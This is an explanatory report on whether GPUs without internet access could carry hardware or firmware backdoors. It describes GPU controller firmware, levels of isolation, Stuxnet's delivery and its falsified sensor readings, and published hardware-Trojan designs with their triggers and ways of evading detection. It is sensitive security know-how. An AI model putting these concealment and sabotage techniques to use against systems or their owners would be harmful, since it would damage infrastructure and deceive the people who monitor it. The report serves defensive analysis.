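# Whether GPUs without internet access can be backdoored or sabotaged through hardware or firmware

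## What runs inside a GPU server, and what does "no internet access" mean?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and data centres now use them in large numbers to train and run AI models. They are the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI and simulation. Some owners, mostly governments and companies with sensitive data, keep their GPUs off the internet. The question is whether a GPU with no connection can still carry a malicious change in its circuits or in its firmware (software stored on the device that runs its controllers, below the operating system).

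Isolation prevents an outsider from controlling the machine remotely, but it does not remove anything that was already inside the machine when it arrived or keep out anything that someone carries in later.

It is less clear what such a change could do in practice, partly because the evidence varies widely in strength. Investigators have found some kinds of tampering in real systems, and researchers have built others in a laboratory. Other kinds are only inferred from how the hardware works. These inferences may well be right, but nobody has tested them.

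### The parts of a GPU server

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs and one or two ordinary processors. The ordinary processors and their operating system make up the host. The table lists the parts that matter for tampering, from the chip outwards.

| Part | Job | Does it run code? | Can anyone rewrite it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Does the arithmetic | Yes, the owner's programs | No, the circuits are permanent |
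| Memory beside the die | Holds the model and its data during work | No | Its contents change constantly and vanish without power |
| Voltage regulators | Turn the power supply into the low voltages the die needs | Some contain a small controller | Often the settings, on digital types |
| Small controllers on the die | Start, manage and secure the GPU | Yes | Yes, except for the very first start-up code |
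| Flash memory on the GPU board | Stores start-up firmware, including the VBIOS | No, it stores code for other parts | Yes |
| One-time fuses | Store keys and permanent settings | No | Once only |
| Host driver | Passes work from the host to the GPU | Yes, on the host | Yes |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Controls power, sensors and firmware updates | Yes, it is a small separate computer | Yes |
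| Links and switches between GPUs | Move data from one GPU to another | The switches do | Yes, the switches' firmware |

The small controllers deserve the most attention because an owner can see very little of what they do. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how they work in the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, by recording the traffic between the driver and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks code that the driver sends. The GPU System Processor (GSP) then handles start-up and resource management for the whole GPU. SEC2 handles encryption and has sole access to an identity key that the manufacturer burns into the chip's fuses. The team could not determine which controller does some of the security jobs, because an Nvidia talk conflicts with Nvidia's patents.

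They also read all of the approximately 4.2 million positions in the window through which the host can reach the GPU's control registers. In ordinary mode, roughly 8% returned a value. When they switched on Nvidia's confidential-computing protection, which hides the GPU's work from the host, only 1,042 did. Nvidia has published very little about what those registers control, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether leaving them open is harmless.

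Much of the controllers' firmware comes with the driver, as Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains, rather than being stored on the GPU. GPUs from the Turing generation onwards use this firmware by default. When an H100 starts, the driver places two pieces of GSP firmware in the host's memory and gives the Foundation Security Processor the location of the first. That controller copies in the first piece and checks Nvidia's digital signature before running it. The first piece then loads and checks the second. A copy of the GSP's software may also be stored in flash memory for use before the driver loads, according to Open-IOV's wiki page *GPU Firmware*. A GPU with no internet connection therefore still receives new firmware whenever an administrator installs a new driver.

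The rest of the server has firmware too. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers an eight-GPU machine, lists updatable parts that include the BMC, the host's start-up firmware, the power supplies, the network cards, the solid-state drives, and the switches and signal repeaters on the internal wiring. The list includes parts made by eight companies other than Nvidia. In larger systems, whole racks of GPUs share data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. According to Nvidia's manual for the NVLink switches, they have a BMC and start-up firmware of their own. Nvidia's update guide for its GB200 racks also covers the shelf that supplies the power.

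The BMC is the most exposed of these parts. It has its own network connection and login, separate from the host's. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* explains that administrators can update a B200 server either from the host's operating system or through the BMC, so the BMC is a second way in for anyone who obtains its password. Gu and colleagues list it as one of an attacker's routes to the GPU's settings. If an owner disconnects the host from the internet but forgets the management network, the server is still connected through the BMC.

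### Four degrees of isolation

A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own. It sits on the server's internal wiring (usually a standard called PCIe) and receives its work from the driver. Data going from a GPU to the internet has to leave through the host's network card, the BMC or some other machine on the same network. In large clusters a network card can copy data straight into a GPU's memory without involving the host's processors, but the card is part of the server and the owner can still unplug its cable. Isolating a GPU therefore means isolating the server and the network around it.

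People use "no internet access" to describe quite different arrangements. The baseline for comparison is an ordinary connection, where the server can reach outside addresses and may accept requests from them. A hidden function could then request instructions from whoever wrote it, if it could get the host or the BMC to relay the request.

A private cluster behind a firewall is more isolated. Its servers can exchange data with each other, but the firewall blocks most traffic to and from outside. Some paths usually remain, such as a server that fetches software updates or an administrator's laptop that connects to both sides of the firewall. The protection depends on the firewall's rules, which are software that people can get wrong.

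A network with one-way transfer replaces the firewall with hardware, often called a data diode, that physically passes data in only one direction. A secret network generally lets data in and stops it from leaving, which protects the secrets, but a malicious file can still get in. A power plant may do the reverse, sending out its sensor readings and refusing all incoming data, which blocks remote commands but doesn't keep the readings private.

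A fully air-gapped computer or network has no wired or wireless link to any outside network. People carry data across the gap on USB sticks, disks or laptops. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably used removable media to enter a plant that had no internet connection. An air gap more often surrounds a network than a single machine. Thousands of GPUs may exchange data freely inside it, so a problem in one server can still spread to others.

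Organisations do run large numbers of GPUs without internet access. The clearest public example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a processor and a GPU. It moved to a classified network in 2025 and then began running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use it. The laboratory calls the network classified but does not call it air-gapped, and a classified network can link several sites, so Venado may not meet the strictest definition. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) reports that the machine opened in April 2024 and spent about a year on other science before the move, though the plan was always to put it on the secure network.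 The move would not have undone any earlier tampering.

Commercial suppliers now offer the strictest form as a product. Google began general sales of its Gemini models for air-gapped data centres in August 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) named three Singapore government technology agencies among the early adopters, and Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* names the same three. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes the air-gapped version as fully disconnected and running on Google-supplied hardware, with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs among the options. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported a similar offer to US government agencies, built on Nvidia's open models. These are product announcements, which are weaker evidence than a named machine in operation, but they show that a customer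 can cut itself off from the internet and still depend on a supplier for the hardware and everything that runs on it.

### Backdoors, sabotage and accidents

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives someone other than the owner access to a system or control over it. A BMC that accepted a second password, unknown to the owner, would have a backdoor. Sabotage is a deliberate change that makes a system fail, slow down or give wrong results, such as firmware that secretly lowers a GPU's speed. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip after its sale. A chip that stopped working unless its maker renewed a licence each year would have a kill switch, whether or not the buyer knew about it.

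A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuits of a chip or board. For example, someone could add a tiny counter to the part of a GPU that multiplies numbers, so that once the counter reaches a very large value, the GPU starts to get one digit wrong in some of its answers. The condition that activates a hidden modification is its trigger, and what the modification then does is its payload. In this example, the trigger is the counter reaching its limit and the payload is the wrong digit. The counter is a hardware Trojan because it changes the circuits, and it is also sabotage because it causes wrong answers. Altered firmware can have a trigger and a payload too. For example, it could shut the server down on a set date.

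Researchers broadly agree on what a Trojan could do. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, list leaked data, denial of service and corrupted operation. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite an earlier academic survey and expect that a Trojan in a GPU could corrupt a model or extract information from it. They add that someone who attacks an AI system may want to slow it down or make it less accurate, whereas a traditional intruder would want its files. They don't report any Trojan found in a GPU, so their paper gives reason to take the possibility seriously but isn't evidence that it has happened.

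These changes are all deliberate, but complicated hardware also contains plenty of accidental flaws, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found several in the H100's confidential-computing mode. In that mode, the driver encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GSP but leaves much of their metadata readable. Someone who controlled the host could see which commands were in progress and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia, and nothing in their account suggests that the weakness was deliberate.

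An air gap makes an accidental flaw much harder to exploit, because an attacker has to reach the machine after discovering the flaw. Someone who makes a deliberate change can build in the trigger beforehand and never need access again. However, it is hard to tell from the outside whether a weakness was planted, because it can look exactly like an ordinary mistake.

### Who has access to a GPU during its life

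A deliberate change needs someone with access. A GPU passes through many hands before its owner switches it on, usually in this order:

1. Design. The vendor's engineers describe the circuits, using design software from other companies.
2. Bought-in circuit blocks. Outside firms license ready-made pieces, such as memory connections, which the vendor places in its own design.
3. Fabrication. A foundry, usually a separate company, turns the finished design into silicon. Its staff and the makers of its masks (the stencils for the circuits) handle the complete layout.
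4. Packaging. A foundry or specialist firm joins the die to memory chips from another manufacturer and tests the result.
5. Board assembly. Contract manufacturers solder the package onto a board with its regulators and flash memory, load firmware and build the server.
6. Shipping. Freight companies, customs officers, warehouse workers and resellers all have the sealed product in their hands for a time.
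7. Installation. Technicians from the supplier or the owner unpack the servers, connect them and set the first passwords.
8. Updates. The vendor's programmers write new firmware and drivers, the holders of its signing keys approve them, and the owner's administrators install them.
9. Repair. Service staff open the server and swap parts, and a replacement part has its own history of design, manufacture and shipping.

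The people early in the list can make the deepest changes, but they rarely know which customer will receive a particular chip. A freight worker or repair technician may know whose machine it is but has far less power to alter the silicon.

An air gap doesn't protect the server during the first six stages, because the server is not yet behind it. After that, updates and repairs bring new files and parts across the gap for as long as the server is in service. Nvidia's update instructions for B200 administrators start with a download from its customer portal, so someone at an air-gapped site has to download the files on a connected computer and carry them in. The installation times Nvidia gives for package 26.07.1 assume that the server already has package 26.03.1, and the numbering suggests that updates may come every few months.

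## How did Stuxnet damage a plant that was not connected to the internet?

Stuxnet was malware designed to reprogram the industrial controllers, or small computers, that ran uranium centrifuges, almost certainly those at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It is the best-documented case of sabotage behind an air gap, and it is evidence that a hidden change can reach an isolated machine, recognise it and damage it without anyone sending instructions. The attackers changed files on Windows computers and the logic inside the controllers but did not alter the chips, so Stuxnet is not evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in a chip.

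Most of the public evidence comes from people who analysed the code. The fullest description is the *Stuxnet dossier* from the security company Symantec, revised in February 2011. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, added an engineering analysis in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), which compared the code with photographs and video from inside the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programmes, compared the code with UN inspectors' counts of centrifuges. These analysts mostly agree on what the code would do to a plant with the configuration it targeted, but they are much less sure what it did at Natanz, partly because, as Langner notes, there is no information on how many controllers it infected.

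### The plant and its controllers

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tall metal tube called a rotor. Natanz used the IR-1, a fragile model based on a European design from around 1970. Iran arranged its IR-1s in cascades of 164 machines, each cascade passing the gas through 15 stages. The rotors broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials who put the failure rate at up to 10% a year even in normal operation. Iran coped by fitting every centrifuge with fast valves that could isolate it if it failed, so the rest of the cascade could keep running until an engineer replaced the broken machine.

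Siemens controllers operated the valves and motors. These controllers have no screen or keyboard, so an engineer writes the program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, using Siemens software called Step 7, then plugs the computer into the controller and loads it. After that, the controller runs by itself. The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers had to get their code onto a computer that an engineer would later plug in.

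### An earlier version for valves and a later one for motors

The oldest known version, which Symantec numbered 0.5, attacked the valves. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it was in circulation by November 2007 and may have been in development as early as November 2005. It spread only by infecting Step 7 project files, which store a controller's program. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* announcement adds that engineers could carry those files on USB sticks, and that this version stopped spreading on 4 July 2009. According to Langner, somebody sent a sample to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Symantec published its analysis in February 2013.

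The later versions, from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010, attacked the motors that spin the rotors and could copy themselves from one computer to another. They still contained the valve code but never ran it. The valve attack had come first, but the unused code misled the first analysts. Symantec took it for unfinished work, and Langner assumed that the simple attack on the motors had preceded the complicated one on the valves.

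### Three accounts of how it got in

The best-supported account is that removable drives carried the malware into the plant. Its code contains instructions for spreading this way, and from March 2010 it also exploited a Windows flaw that let it run automatically from an infected drive. Albright and colleagues suggest that staff could have unknowingly infected a drive at a personal computer and taken it to work. However, the code shows only that Stuxnet could spread this way. Symantec described its own account of the attack as speculation, and nobody has publicly identified a drive that carried the malware into the plant.

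A second account is that contractors carried Stuxnet into the plant. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded which computers it had passed through and when. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. At one of them, the same USB stick had infected three computers. Langner (2011) found this tracing plausible but could not check it, because he did not have the data. He later argued that the attackers had targeted contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's and whose staff would sooner or later plug their own laptops and USB sticks into its most important systems. The records support this well for the spread outside the plant, but Symantec identified the five organisations only by letter, and its figures don't show which of them, if any, took the malware into Natanz.

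The third account, that an intelligence service recruited an engineer, rests on journalism rather than on the code. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that the Dutch service had recruited an Iranian engineer who got inside Natanz. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant instead described the recruit as a Dutchman. Symantec's scenario allowed for a willing insider, but no published technical evidence confirms that there was one.

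These accounts may not conflict, because they may describe different years. Langner points out that somebody had to install the early version directly on an engineer's computer or hand over an infected project file, which someone with access could have done. Later versions spread much more aggressively, which he takes as a sign that the attackers had lost such a person. If he is right, an insider could have delivered the attack on the valves, and contractors could have unknowingly delivered the attack on the motors.

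### From the first computer to the controller

Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Symantec calls "unpatched". That is more accurate than the usual description, "previously unknown", because two of them had already been published or used. A security magazine had published details of a flaw in the Windows printing service in April 2009, and other malware had used the removable-drive flaw in November 2008, although nobody recognised it until later. These two flaws helped Stuxnet spread, and the other two gave it greater privileges on a computer it had already reached. It also exploited a fifth flaw that was about two years old.

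The 2010 versions also used stolen certificates. Windows checks digital signatures to judge whether a driver comes from a legitimate company, and the attackers signed their drivers with certificates belonging to Realtek Semiconductor and JMicron Technology. Symantec suspected that someone had stolen them in person from the two companies' offices, because the offices are close together. The certificate authority Verisign revoked both certificates in July 2010, about six months after the attackers signed the first driver.

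Symantec believes Stuxnet first spread between computers on the plant's internal network. The computers that programmed the controllers were often not on any network, so it probably reached them on a removable drive. On a computer with Step 7, it replaced the software component that Step 7 uses to exchange data with a controller. The replacement passed on most requests unchanged but interfered with 16 of the 109 functions, including those for reading and writing the controller's program, which let it add its own code.

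First, Stuxnet checked that it had the right controller. The later version required a particular Siemens model and communications module, and at least 33 frequency converters (power supplies that set a motor's speed) from either Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran. If the equipment did not match, the malware left the controller alone. The earlier version carried a description of how the valves and stages were arranged. Symantec's technical paper *Stuxnet 0.5* explains that the code counted how many devices matched this description, attacked only if the count passed a threshold, and selected the six most valuable cascades of a possible 18.

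These checks are also the best evidence that Natanz was the target. *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* (Albright and Stricker, 2010) cautioned that the converters alone did not prove it, because other industries use them too. The numbers in the code are stronger evidence. One of the motor speeds is 1,064 hertz, or turns per second, and a government official had given the Institute that figure for the IR-1 in mid-2008, two years before anyone discovered Stuxnet. Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) showed that the valve code handles a table of 984 entries in six groups of 164, which is the size of six cascades at Natanz.

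### Working without instructions from outside

Computers infected with Stuxnet that had an internet connection reported to servers the attackers controlled, and could download new versions of the malware from them. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. But the attackers could not expect the most important computers to be connected, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the malware itself. Copies on the same internal network compared versions, and older copies updated from newer ones, so an update that reached one computer inside the plant could spread to the others.

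The attackers therefore had very little control once the code was inside a controller. Langner found nothing in it that would have let them call off the attack. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the attackers' servers, which ended any contact with infected computers in the country. But a controller that already held the malicious code could still carry out the attack on schedule.

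Planning everything in advance also meant that changes at the plant could make the attack fail. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner judges that this would have made the valve attack useless. The later version would not have attacked any cascade that ran on another company's converters. The attackers also could not keep the malware where they wanted it. Langner thinks contractors carried it to their other clients. He rules out the popular story that it escaped from Natanz when an engineer's laptop caught it from a controller, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that spreads.

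### What the code did to the centrifuges

The valve attack exploited the valves that Iran relied on to contain breakages. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) describes its likely effect. In each cascade, the code shut the three valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges while gas continued to flow into the other 54. The pressure in those 54 rose to about five times normal near the point where the gas entered, and then the attack stopped. At that pressure, the gas against the rotor wall is close to turning solid, and a solid deposit can unbalance a rotor and wreck it. The Institute estimated that one attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or all 54 in the worst case.

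Langner believes the attackers stopped at that point on purpose. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed at once, Iranian engineers would have looked for the cause and probably found it. Rotors that wore out early would look like the plant's usual problems. In the plant's first phase of operation, up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed, which is close to what the Institute's calculation predicts. The Institute acknowledged that incompetent operation could also explain the crashes.

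The later attack was simpler. The code monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then commanded them to go up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and returned them to normal. Roughly 27 days later, it commanded them to go down to 2 hertz and back up to 1,064 hertz, which took 50 minutes. The two sequences then alternated, about a month apart. At 1,410 hertz, the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 metres per second, and Albright and colleagues estimate that its aluminium can withstand at most 440 to 450 metres per second.

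The rotors may never have reached the speeds the code commanded. Fifteen minutes was perhaps too short to get to 1,410 hertz, and in the slow phase the rotors may have slowed by less than 200 hertz before the code sped them up again. Even an incomplete change could do damage, because a rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds and can break as it passes through them.

It isn't clear why the attackers changed their method. The Institute concluded that they wanted to destroy more centrifuges than they could by manipulating the valves. Langner thought it possible that the first attack had achieved nothing, or that new people had taken over the operation and were less worried about being discovered. The later version certainly carried a greater risk of discovery. It could slow down an entire cascade and speed it up again, and Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard the change if they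 had taken off their ear protection.

### False readings in the control room

The sabotage could continue for months only if the operators did not notice it, so Stuxnet hid its changes to the controllers. If an engineer used an infected computer to inspect a controller's program, the altered Siemens software returned a clean copy. If the engineer loaded a new program, the software infected it during the transfer.

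Stuxnet also concealed what the machines were doing. Before closing any valves, the early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then played them in a loop to the control room screens and the automatic alarms for as long as the attack lasted. Langner thinks the code also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the pressure-relief valves stayed shut, though he was less certain of this.

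Analysts disagree about how the later version hid its attack from the operators. Symantec reported that it stored the normal motor speeds and played them back to the monitoring software during an attack. Langner contends that only the valve attack replayed recordings. In his account, the later code just suspended the controller's normal program, so the monitoring software kept reading the last speed left in the controller's memory. Rotors normally spin at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would not have looked odd. In either case, operators watching the motor speeds would have seen normal values, but Langner could not establish from pictures of the control room whether they were watching them.

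Albright and colleagues note that the later version switched off the converters' warnings. It also suspended a routine that normally runs in the controller ten times a second to catch urgent problems. Symantec warned that operators who realised something was wrong might have been unable to shut the machines down safely. But the attackers did not disable the separate system that isolates failing centrifuges, which Langner takes as a sign that they did not want to destroy everything at once.

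### How many centrifuges did Iran lose?

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692 installed in November 2009. That is roughly one in nine, though popular accounts often say a fifth. Albright and colleagues derived the estimate from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited Natanz. They inferred that the roughly 1,000 centrifuges Iran removed and replaced in late 2009 or early 2010 had broken. The problems were concentrated in one section of the plant, where the inspectors' report of February 2010 listed 11 of 18 cascades, or 1,804 centrifuges, as disconnected.

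Inspectors' counts of centrifuges do not show why machines were removed. Some of the 1,000 would have failed anyway. The whole section might have contained badly made machines, although Albright and colleagues wondered why such machines would have run for so long before failing. The Agency did not know which frequency converters the plant used, so nobody could confirm that they were the kind the code targeted. The loss could also be higher than 1,000, because Iran may have replaced broken machines elsewhere in the plant before the inspectors' next report.

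Iranian officials, who had reason to play down the damage, gave conflicting accounts of it. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". That same month, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said his staff had found the virus in time to prevent any harm.

Langner matched the 984 table entries to the 1,000 lost centrifuges, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the table belongs to the valve attack, which the 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet contained but did not run. The table helps identify the plant but provides little evidence about the losses that winter.

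The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is just as uncertain. Langner estimated a two-year delay, but the plant produced enriched uranium faster in the months when the centrifuges disappeared, and Iran had thousands of spares. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a newspaper report, quotes a draft in which the Institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the growth of its uranium stockpile.

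### Who was responsible?

Most analysts and journalists attribute Stuxnet to a joint operation by the United States and Israel, code-named Olympic Games. The main source is David Sanger's June 2012 reporting in the New York Times, which drew on conversations with senior officials. Neither government had acknowledged the operation as of April 2026, according to the Slovenian news report *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026).

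The code does not identify who wrote it, but it suggests what resources they had. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months, plus testers and managers, the plant's design documents and a replica of its control equipment. Langner argued that they must also have tested the attacks on working IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones behave differently. Only a government could plausibly have done that. Identifying the United States and Israel in particular depends on motive and on what the officials told Sanger.

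### How far the comparison with GPUs holds

Stuxnet's way of getting in applies almost directly to an air-gapped GPU cluster, since people also bring updates and spare parts into one by hand. A contractor who services several customers could take the same infected laptop to all of them, as Langner thinks happened in Iran. A modified GPU could also activate without ever receiving a signal, by checking what kind of system it was in and how long it had been running, as Stuxnet did.

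False readings may be the most important similarity between Stuxnet and an attack on GPUs. An owner normally learns a GPU's temperature, speed and firmware version from the driver or the BMC, which get much of that information from the GPU's own controllers. If someone had altered the firmware on those controllers, it could report normal figures while the GPU did something else. This is an inference from how the hardware reports on itself, and Stuxnet demonstrates only the principle. One possible defence is a power meter outside the server, whose readings would not pass through the GPU's firmware, just as the sound of the rotors at Natanz did not pass through the infected controllers.

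The attackers' easiest step at Natanz was running their own code on the controllers, which did not require programs to be signed. Langner found that once Stuxnet reached the controllers, it used ordinary features of the Siemens products and needed no unknown flaws. This step would be much harder on a modern GPU such as the H100, which requires a signature on its GSP firmware. An attacker would have to get around that check or obtain the signing key. Thieves do sometimes obtain such keys, as the Realtek and JMicron certificates show.

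Stuxnet's method of physical damage does not apply well to GPUs. The rotors in Iran's centrifuges were already running close to the speeds at which they break, so changing their speed by about a third for a few minutes could plausibly destroy them. A GPU has nothing comparable to a rotor spinning a thousand times a second. It would probably be easier to make a GPU slow, unreliable or prone to wrong results than to destroy it.

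Stuxnet's developers also needed detailed knowledge of one secret plant. Sabotaging GPUs in general would require much less, since an attacker could buy the same model and test on it for as long as they liked. Langner made a similar argument about power stations and chemical plants, which use standard equipment from a few suppliers. But to sabotage only one organisation's work, an attacker would still need to know something about its systems, and that information could go out of date, as it did when Iran rearranged its cascades.

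Langner explains that the plant's engineers could also have removed Stuxnet from an infected controller by loading a legitimate program from a clean computer. A GPU owner might be able to replace altered firmware in the same way, but could not remove a malicious circuit by loading new software.

There are also reports of tampered hardware in the Iranian case, though the evidence is thinner. Langner writes that, before Stuxnet, saboteurs had supplied the nuclear programme with manipulated mechanical and electrical equipment. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant, causing limited damage.

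## Can a malicious circuit be added before a GPU reaches its owner?

Someone with the right access could add a malicious circuit to a GPU before it reaches its owner. Researchers have built such circuits, called hardware Trojans, into simpler chips such as ordinary processors and small AI accelerators, and one team had its altered processor manufactured. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a Trojan in a commercial data-centre GPU or confirmed finding one there. The evidence for cruder tampering is stronger, because intelligence services have intercepted equipment on its way to buyers and modified it.

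### What an attacker needs at each stage

A Trojan usually needs a trigger because the manufacturer's tests would probably expose a payload that ran all the time. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off in designing the trigger. A trigger that requires a long series of unlikely events will almost never go off during testing, but it takes more circuitry, which is easier to find by inspecting the chip or measuring its power consumption.

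Testing can't cover everything a chip might do. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) calculates that even a small processor, with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of fast memory, has at least 2 to the power 655,872 possible states, one for each combination of its stored bits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so an attacker who picks a rare state as the trigger for a malicious circuit can expect the chip to pass.

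Someone inside the design team can add a Trojan most easily, because they can read the whole design and write the Trojan in the same language as the rest of the chip. A supplier can also add one to a circuit block it sells to the chip's designer, as can anyone who controls the software that generates the circuits. The main obstacle is that other engineers review and simulate the design before it goes to the foundry.

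Those reviews can miss weaknesses. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) warn that weaknesses introduced before manufacture can stay undetected until the chip is in use. They sent 31 simulated requests to the module that receives configuration commands in NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia. The module accepted all 31 and forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. They don't call this a backdoor, because another part of a complete chip might do the checking. They could run the test only because Nvidia had published the design, which it has not done for GPUs such as the H100.

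An attacker at the foundry knows less about the chip and can change less of it. The foundry receives the layout, a geometric drawing of every transistor and wire without labels explaining what they do. The attacker has to work out which wires matter and fit the Trojan into existing gaps, because they can't enlarge the chip or move its components. Yang and colleagues point out that chips usually have gaps, since their standard circuits typically fill only 60 to 70% of the area. The attacker also doesn't know which tests the vendor will run on the finished chips. But the vendor has already finished checking the design, so anything added at the foundry faces fewer checks.

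People who package the chip or assemble the board can't redesign the silicon, but they can add or swap the components around it. The part they use has to work with the existing wiring and not look out of place to the factory's inspectors. In the Hermes attack, which Smith and Ingram mention, researchers with physical access to a GPU recorded the unencrypted traffic on its PCIe connection and reconstructed the entire AI model from it. A hidden component on the board could perhaps record the same traffic, though this is an inference. On an air-gapped machine, the component would still have to get the data out.

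A freight worker or customs officer has to open the box, make a change and reseal it without causing a suspicious delay.

King and colleagues thought that only well-funded groups, such as governments and organised criminals, would try to add a malicious circuit, because modifying a chip is so expensive.

### Demonstrations in ordinary processors

King and colleagues built the first general-purpose malicious processor, the Illinois Malicious Processor, by altering an open-source design called the Leon3. They ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. Its speed of 40 megahertz is very slow by modern standards, but it was a complete computer with Linux and a network connection.

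Researchers made two separate changes to a processor design of about 1.8 million logic gates. The first added 959 gates (0.05%). When a particular sequence of bytes passed through the processor, it stopped keeping ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory, and any program could then take full control of the machine. The second added 1,341 gates (0.08%) and let the processor run firmware that the operating system could not see. The researchers used this firmware to create a backdoor. After a special network packet arrived, the computer accepted one fixed password for every account, including the administrator's.

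The backdoor was hard to notice from the machine's speed. Logging in through it and stealing a file slowed other programs by 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when someone did the same with the real password. Leaving the hidden firmware on permanently raised the slowdown to 13%. The team didn't test any methods for detecting Trojans. They argued that functional tests would probably miss the change, and that taking a chip apart could take a week and cost up to $250,000, so a buyer could examine only a few samples.

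An air gap would have blocked the network packet, but King and colleagues note that the first block of data on a USB stick could serve the same purpose. The University of Illinois' *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware* quotes InfoWorld as saying that the attack would take a lot of work to carry out in the real world.

Five years later, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way to sabotage a chip without adding any gates. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Changing the dopants in a few existing transistors can make their output stick at a constant value. The wiring stays the same, so the chip would look normal under an optical microscope.

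They applied the idea to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, whose output programs can use to create encryption keys. In its last step, the generator encrypts one 128-bit value using another as the key, so the output looks random almost regardless of what went in. Becker (2013) explains in slides from the original conference that the Trojan fixes all of one value and most of the other, so that only a chosen number of bits, n, still vary. Someone who knows the fixed bits has to try only 2 to the power n possibilities to guess a key. If n is 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to try. The output still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness from NIST, the US standards institute.

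Intel's design also has a built-in self-test, which runs a fixed input through the circuit and compares a short checksum with a stored one. An attacker can pass this test by choosing fixed bits that give the right checksum.

Yang and colleagues explain that someone can find the hardware Trojan reported in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* by stripping the chip layer by layer and imaging it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so it is useful for checking samples but not the chips an owner plans to use. The researchers who developed the Trojan claimed only that it would resist most detection techniques, so the headline overstated their result.

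The method is also less suited to a GPU than to a random-number generator. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can only alter existing transistors will struggle to build a complicated trigger, so the payload tends to be active all the time. Constant sabotage could go unnoticed in a random-number generator because nobody knows in advance what it should produce. A transistor stuck at one value in a GPU's arithmetic circuits would probably fail the maker's tests, because the correct results are known.

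Yang and colleagues then built a tiny Trojan that normal software was unlikely to set off. They added it to the OR1200, another open-source processor, and had the chip manufactured with 65-nanometre technology. The trigger is a capacitor, which stores electric charge. It gains a little charge each time a certain wire switches, and the charge slowly leaks away. The team chose a wire that switches when a program divides by zero, which normal software rarely does. If a program divides by zero many times in quick succession, the capacitor fills up and the payload gives that program full control of the processor.

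The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, and the Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip. Standard cells are the small ready-made blocks that designers build chips from. An equivalent trigger made from digital logic needed 91 of them, while the analog version needed as few as one. The attack worked on the manufactured chips, and a range of benchmark programs did not set it off.

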